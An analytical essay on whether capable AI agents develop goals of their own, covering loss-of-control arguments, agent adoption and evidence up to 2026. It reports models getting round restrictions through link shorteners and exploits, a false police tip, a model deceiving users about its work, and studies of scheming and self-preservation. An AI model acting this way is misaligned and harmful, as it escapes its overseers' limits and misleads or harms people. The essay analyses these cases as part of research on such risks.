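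Long tasks are full of obstacles. Suppose a project has 100 unexpected problems, and an AI fails unless it recovers from every one. If it recovers from each problem 90% of the time, it has about a 0.003% chance of finishing, compared with 37% if it recovers 99% of the time. Developers who want an AI to finish such projects therefore have to train it to return to its target almost every time something gets in the way. Returning to a target like this is what Soares means by wanting, so he considers the ability to do long tasks and the tendency to want things to be more or less the same fact.

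Soares adds that the AI may not want what its developers trained it to want. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they came to want things like good food and company, and eventually invented birth control. An AI might similarly acquire a jumble of goals that led to high scores in training but later diverge from what its developers intended. If people tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle. He concludes that people shouldn't build such systems until they know how to give them the right goals.

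If he is right, the length of the tasks an AI can complete also roughly measures how strongly it pursues goals. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that the software tasks leading systems can complete half the time have doubled in length every three to four months since 2024. Developers would then move quickly from highly capable tools to agents, even if they would prefer to stop at tools.

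### Planning without wanting

The natural reply is that a system can plan without wanting anything. If a user asks the route planner for the cheapest way to reach Lyon, it works around strikes and sold-out trains. If the user then asks for the most scenic way, it applies the same skill to the new target and doesn't try to defend the old one. A novelist can likewise plan an excellent bank robbery without wanting to rob a bank. A chess program overcomes nearly everything its opponent does on the board, but it won't try to stop someone from knocking the board over.

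Soares could answer that the novelist still wants something, such as to finish the novel. He could also point out that, by his definition, the whole system in the automated version of the basil example "wants" a healthy plant, even though the predictor inside it doesn't. The argument that a system can plan without wanting is therefore a good defense only of the predictor.

Even so, the definition is not enough to support the argument for loss of control, which depends on the agent keeping its goal after the user has changed their mind. If an agent wants whatever its instructions tell it to want, a user can change its goal by changing the instructions. Such an agent could be extremely persistent in getting past a sold-out train and still obey an instruction to stop looking. Soares therefore needs his additional claim that training will instill goals other than the intended ones, which he admits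 he supports with even less argument than the rest.

A later review on the same page describes three ways to avoid the danger. An agent could want to finish a long task but care more about acting with integrity. Developers could design its motivation so that betraying its users never appealed to it. Or people could choose not to build AI that carries out long tasks by itself, for instance by using oracles and keeping humans involved. Only the last option relies on the skeptics' old forecast, and the reviewer mentions economic pressure against it. The other two require developers to control what an agent wants, which Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't yet do.

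The two views make different predictions. Suppose developers give an agent a month-long project and, after two weeks, tell it to abandon the project and help a competitor. If planning is separate from wanting, the agent should switch as easily as the route planner does, and longer projects shouldn't make it more reluctant. If Soares is right, resistance should become more common as agents get better at long projects, unless developers find a way to train it out. The test would only work if the agent couldn't tell it was being tested.

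### Two different reasons for confidence

Skeptics who expect agents can reach the same low estimate of risk for opposite reasons. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that a powerful agent has seriously wrong goals and that human controls fail to contain it. Someone who shares Boudry's view might put the chance of wrong goals at 1% and the chance that controls would then fail at 50%, for a total of 0.5%. Someone closer to Narayanan and Kapoor might put them at 50% and 1%, for the same total. A worried researcher might say 50% and 40%, for a total of 20%.

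A skeptic's reasons determine which evidence should change their mind. If experiments showed agents secretly pursuing goals that nobody gave them, the first skeptic would have to raise the estimate a great deal. The second skeptic already expected something like this and would be more troubled by an agent that got past several independent controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about what happens later. The AI Futures members expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman,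 so they think developers will have to get its goals right.

The AI Futures Project compares using ordinary security against a superintelligent opponent to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Spy agencies use passwords too, but they also put great effort into making sure their employees aren't working for the enemy. The comparison depends on the AI being far more capable than the people and systems guarding against it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be, because they expect people to have their own AI and don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

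Each side has described circumstances in which the other would be right. The AI Futures Project accepts that controls might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Part of the dispute is still about forecasts, but they now concern how capable agents will be and how much of the work people will still do. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments challenge the speed and scale of the changes the worried side predicts, but not the direction.

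In a note from September 2026, Narayanan also defends the human bottleneck that Gwern expected competition to remove. He writes that people don't have to take part in every task, but they need enough points of contact with the overall process to stay in control. He thinks this could fail if AI research became a closed loop in which AI systems built their successors without people. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power, which Aguirre would limit.

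## How agents were built and adopted, 2023 to 2026

Whether people keep as much contact with AI's work as Narayanan wants depends on which agents companies sell and how customers use them. Evidence about both from the past few years is relevant to all three forecasts, about building, use and lasting goals.

### From hobby projects to paid assistants

In the spring of 2023, hobbyists released the first widely known agents based on language models, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. These were free programs that ran an existing model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program had the model break it into tasks, carry out one of them and use the result to choose the next. This design resembles the program that watered the basil plant, with a chatbot's model in place of the predictor. The agents often repeated themselves or lost track of what they were doing, so they weren't much use for serious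 work, but their makers hadn't needed to train a model or ask anyone's permission to build them.

Companies then released their own agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025, using stricter criteria than the previous index. To qualify, an agent had to be able to use software tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer and handle vague requests. Developers released 24 of the 30, or added major agentic features to them, during 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity launched in 2022 to answer questions and gained the ability to act later.

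Some coding agents can do more than coding. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and much office work can be done that way, so Staufer and colleagues count it as a general-purpose agent. It also writes and runs new code, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted to forbid outside predefined constraints.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. In early 2026, it and the programs derived from it grew faster than any earlier open-source project. The big consumer companies followed. Meta promoted Muse, an agent that is free to use, as a future equal of Instagram and WhatsApp, and OpenAI launched its Dots on September 29, 2026.

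OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". A dot might notice that the user's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or keep looking for customers as the user's business grows. Giving a dot such a task is very close to telling a route planner to "keep my travel costs down" for a year. Since December 2, OpenAI has included dots in its $20-a-month subscription.

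The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot at the launch, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill out an insurance form after finding his company's lease and searching city websites. These are ordinary tasks of the kind people used to give to a human assistant.

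Developers built general-purpose agents, so anyone who expected general AI to remain a tool by default, as Karnofsky did in 2012, was wrong about what companies would sell.

### What the agents may do alone

Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the user only watches.

| Kind of agent | Number in the index | Usual level of autonomy |
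|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during setup, often 3 to 5 once running |

Six business agents could start work without anyone's involvement when a new email arrived or a database changed. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene before the agent finished.

Gwern expected competition to eliminate the human check. So far, developers have mostly removed it from low-risk steps and kept it for high-risk ones. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands. Browser agents that ask for approval usually do so only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. A dot that finds a lower price for a television will start a refund request only if the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also requires approval for purchases through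 its Wallet feature. Requiring approval for these transactions is sensible if money is the main thing at stake, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a misleading email, which costs the user nothing at the time.

People can also usually stop an agent. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30, but four agents that run by themselves had no documented stop option. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and didn't test the products, so some of the four may have an undocumented one.

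The same product can be both a tool and an agent. A ChatGPT user can ask a question and then, in the same window, have the system fill in forms on a website. Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not realize when a request will have real consequences. Combining both in one subscription is also awkward for regulators who want to treat tools and agents differently.

### Products made of parts

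Some of these products are built much like Drexler's services. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells an agent builder called Breeze. HubSpot coordinates the work, OpenAI supplies the language model, and a separate layer called PurpleLlama helps with protection. The customer fills in templates and sets permissions. Breeze mostly acts on the customer's own records, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere. Its actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

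The resemblance is limited because Drexler originally expected ability to be spread over many specialized systems, whereas nearly all the agents in the index depend on three families of general models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers, but the options are still general models. With so few families, an agent and its monitor could easily run on the same one, which would weaken the protection Drexler expected from variety.

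Splitting a product among several suppliers can also leave nobody responsible for testing the whole. HubSpot's customers can use Breeze in ways the company can't foresee, without being able to inspect the OpenAI model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30 agents.

### How much people use them

Counting agents is much easier than finding out what people do with them. Even the number of accounts can be a poor guide to how much people use them. Muse is free, so someone could open an account out of curiosity and never return to it or let it spend money.

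The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. An even bigger problem is that "at least experimenting" covers both a bank that runs its payments through agents and a bank where two analysts tried one for a week. The survey also came before OpenClaw, Muse and Dots, so it probably understates how many companies had tried agents by late 2026.

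Future surveys may instead overstate how many companies use agents. OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, so such a company could truthfully report that it has agents even if no employee has ever given one a task.

The most useful figure for the forecast would be the share of work that people hand over to agents without supervising it. The index can't provide that figure because it records what each product permits. An agent that asks for approval before every command is still unsupervised if its user clicks "yes" without reading.

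The result would also depend heavily on whether one counted requests or time saved. If people in an office ask a chatbot 95 short questions a day and give an agent five jobs, the agent gets 5% of the requests. But if each question saves two minutes of work and each job saves four hours, the agent accounts for 86% of the time saved. One could cite this office as evidence that people still mostly want chat, or that they have mostly moved on to agents.

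People still often use AI as something like Karnofsky's tool. Staufer and colleagues included only products that can act, but the most commonly advertised use, for 12 of the 30, is research and summarizing information. In their ordinary chat mode, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans. An agent that reads websites for an hour and then delivers a report pursues a goal during that hour, but a person decides what to do with the report.

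The AI companies themselves seem to be further along in adopting agents. Anthropic's risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model describes heavy use inside the company for coding, generating data and other agentic work, while only certain customers had access. The index leaves out products that a company uses only internally, so it would not have covered this use.

METR, the evaluation group, investigated what AI was doing for research at Anthropic. Its November 2026 findings are the subject of a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.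 ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic redacted some of the most important evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the AI Futures Project's argument that cautious hospitals and banks are the wrong adopters to watch. It also describes an early form of the closed loop that Narayanan would want to regulate.

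### What time horizons measure

The evidence about what agents can do is far better than the evidence about how people use them, and the two are easy to confuse. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Bengio extrapolated in 2025. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

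METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon concerns the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anybody left a model alone for 27 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how widely people use a model or how much they let it do unsupervised. People might use a model with a very long horizon only to answer one-line questions, and let a much weaker one run an inbox unattended.

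An agent that succeeds half the time may or may not save a firm money, depending on how much it costs to check the agent's work. Suppose a job takes a person 27 hours at $60 an hour, or $1,620, and each attempt by an agent costs $100. The firm keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes two attempts on average. The job then costs an average of $240 if automated tests can check each attempt for $20, but $2,600 if a person needs 20 hours to check each one, which is more than having a person do the job. Cheap automated testing probably helps explain why agents caught on early in programming.

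Retrying works less well than this simple calculation assumes. For example, METR reports that on tasks roughly as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying the tasks it always failed would have wasted money.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained, with instructions a new hire could follow, and a computer can usually score the result. The November update added tasks that need more judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. It also explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

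Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar at the research group Epoch AI. Six recent models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

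These results give firms a good reason to keep supervising agents for now. They are weaker evidence that supervision will last, because agents' horizons are growing quickly and their judgment is improving too, though less visibly.

### Persistence or a goal of their own

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for loading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world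 impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a police tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later.

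Anthropic, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), attributes most of its cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The link shorteners are a clear example. The false tip seems different, because no restriction blocked Claude. It looks more like terrible judgment about what makes a harmless example. Neither case shows any sign of a goal that outlasted the task. Claude wanted the web page, in Soares's sense of wanting, only because somebody had given it a job that required the page.

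A more serious incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate for ordinary customers should be much lower.

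Even here, the model was apparently trying to do what the testers had asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and three earlier ones partly on motivated reasoning and partly on a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic benefits from an explanation that doesn't involve hidden goals, but it published its assessment alongside an independent report and said it planned to have METR review the incidents too.

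Persistence alone is worrying, though, because an agent whose job includes finding a way around a sold-out train may also find a way around a limit set by its developers. Soares expects training on long tasks to make agents treat such limits as one more obstacle. The trouble usually ends when a short task does, but a dot with an "ongoing responsibility" has no such end point.

The incidents are fairly strong evidence that agents will sometimes override restrictions to finish an assigned task. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents have lasting goals, because an agent that secretly had such goals and one that was merely persistent could both have behaved this way. A skeptic like Boudry can reasonably point out that persistence is the simpler explanation, but it would be a mistake to count the incidents as evidence that the models have no goals of their own.

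In principle, controlled experiments are better at separating these explanations. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues covers eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. For each experiment, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

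Strategic deception had the broadest evidence. Several experiments had found models scheming or pretending to share their developers' aims, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the models were genuinely pursuing a goal or showing a pattern that the artificial prompts had brought out. They also rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for self-preservation and for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. Those two ratings are the most relevant to lasting goals, and the experiments behind them were few or narrow. The only two experiments on whether AI can copy itself without help produced conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against models being aware of their own situation.

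No experiment scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The reviewers chose experiments partly for their influence, so they suspect they were more likely to see striking results, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. But the models they covered are considerably weaker than those of late 2026, and the reviewers say several of the properties are trending upward.

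Anthropic similarly wrote that it didn't believe its model Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Anthropic could examine the model closely, but it also wanted to use and sell it.

### What drove the change

Profit, rivalry, user demand and ease of construction were all reasons to expect agents, so their arrival doesn't show which mattered most, though the timing gives a little evidence. Companies wanted cheap automated labor as much in 2023 as in 2025, and the hobbyists' agents already had the same basic design as many later products. But most of the agents in the index appeared only once models could finish longer tasks.

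Cost had a similar effect. When Ortiz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why Dots was at first available only to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, he said that it needed a lot of computing and that a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. OpenAI attributes the wider release in December to efficiency improvements. Ability and cost therefore seem to explain when agents arrived, but not why companies worked so hard to improve both. Most likely, they expected to make money from agents.

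Building agents became very easy for firms that could never train a leading model. Apart from the frontier AI companies and the Chinese developers, the firms in the index mostly pay to use GPT, Claude or Gemini and add their own software. This fits Bengio's warning that people could easily turn a capable model into an agent. It is weaker evidence that they could easily do the same with a pure predictor like his, because the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini had already trained these models to follow instructions and use tools.

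OpenClaw is the best evidence that users themselves want agents. People installed it on their own computers without a large company's sales team urging them to. The same was true of the 2023 programs, which attracted attention even though they barely worked. Some of this interest was surely curiosity, which Drexler had listed as a motive, and how fast a project spreads doesn't show how many people found it useful.

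Meta has the clearest financial reason to sell an agent that acts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said it plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. If Muse only recommends a vacuum cleaner and the user buys it in a shop, Meta presumably earns nothing. This gives Meta a reason to let Muse buy things, though not to give it goals of its own. But if Meta also trained Muse on which conversations ended in a purchase, Muse could develop a preference about what its users do, like the route planner that learned to favor a partner airline.

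Journalists have tended to emphasize rivalry. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented Dots as a challenge to Meta at the launch, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) did so again when OpenAI opened it to more subscribers. Zuckerberg had promoted Muse heavily only the week before the launch, too late for that publicity to be why OpenAI built Dots. Rivalry could more easily have influenced Dots' release date and price.

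The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to drop a product like that, and OpenAI did so despite competition. But the discovery didn't persuade OpenAI to hold back Dots, which it launched with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, a model it said was much better aligned.

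Customers can reward careful companies only if they can tell which ones are careful. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet browser, which was among the most autonomous agents in the index. In 2025, security researchers had discovered that attackers could give Comet commands through a malicious web page. A cautious buyer would have had trouble comparing Comet with its competitors on anything except features and price.

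A better test of user demand may now be under way. Since December, OpenAI's $20 subscription has included both an ordinary chatbot and an agent. If subscribers move much of their work to the agent, price and rivalry between companies can't easily explain the shift. OpenAI could measure this within months, ideally by counting hours of work instead of requests, and by tracking how often people read what they approve.
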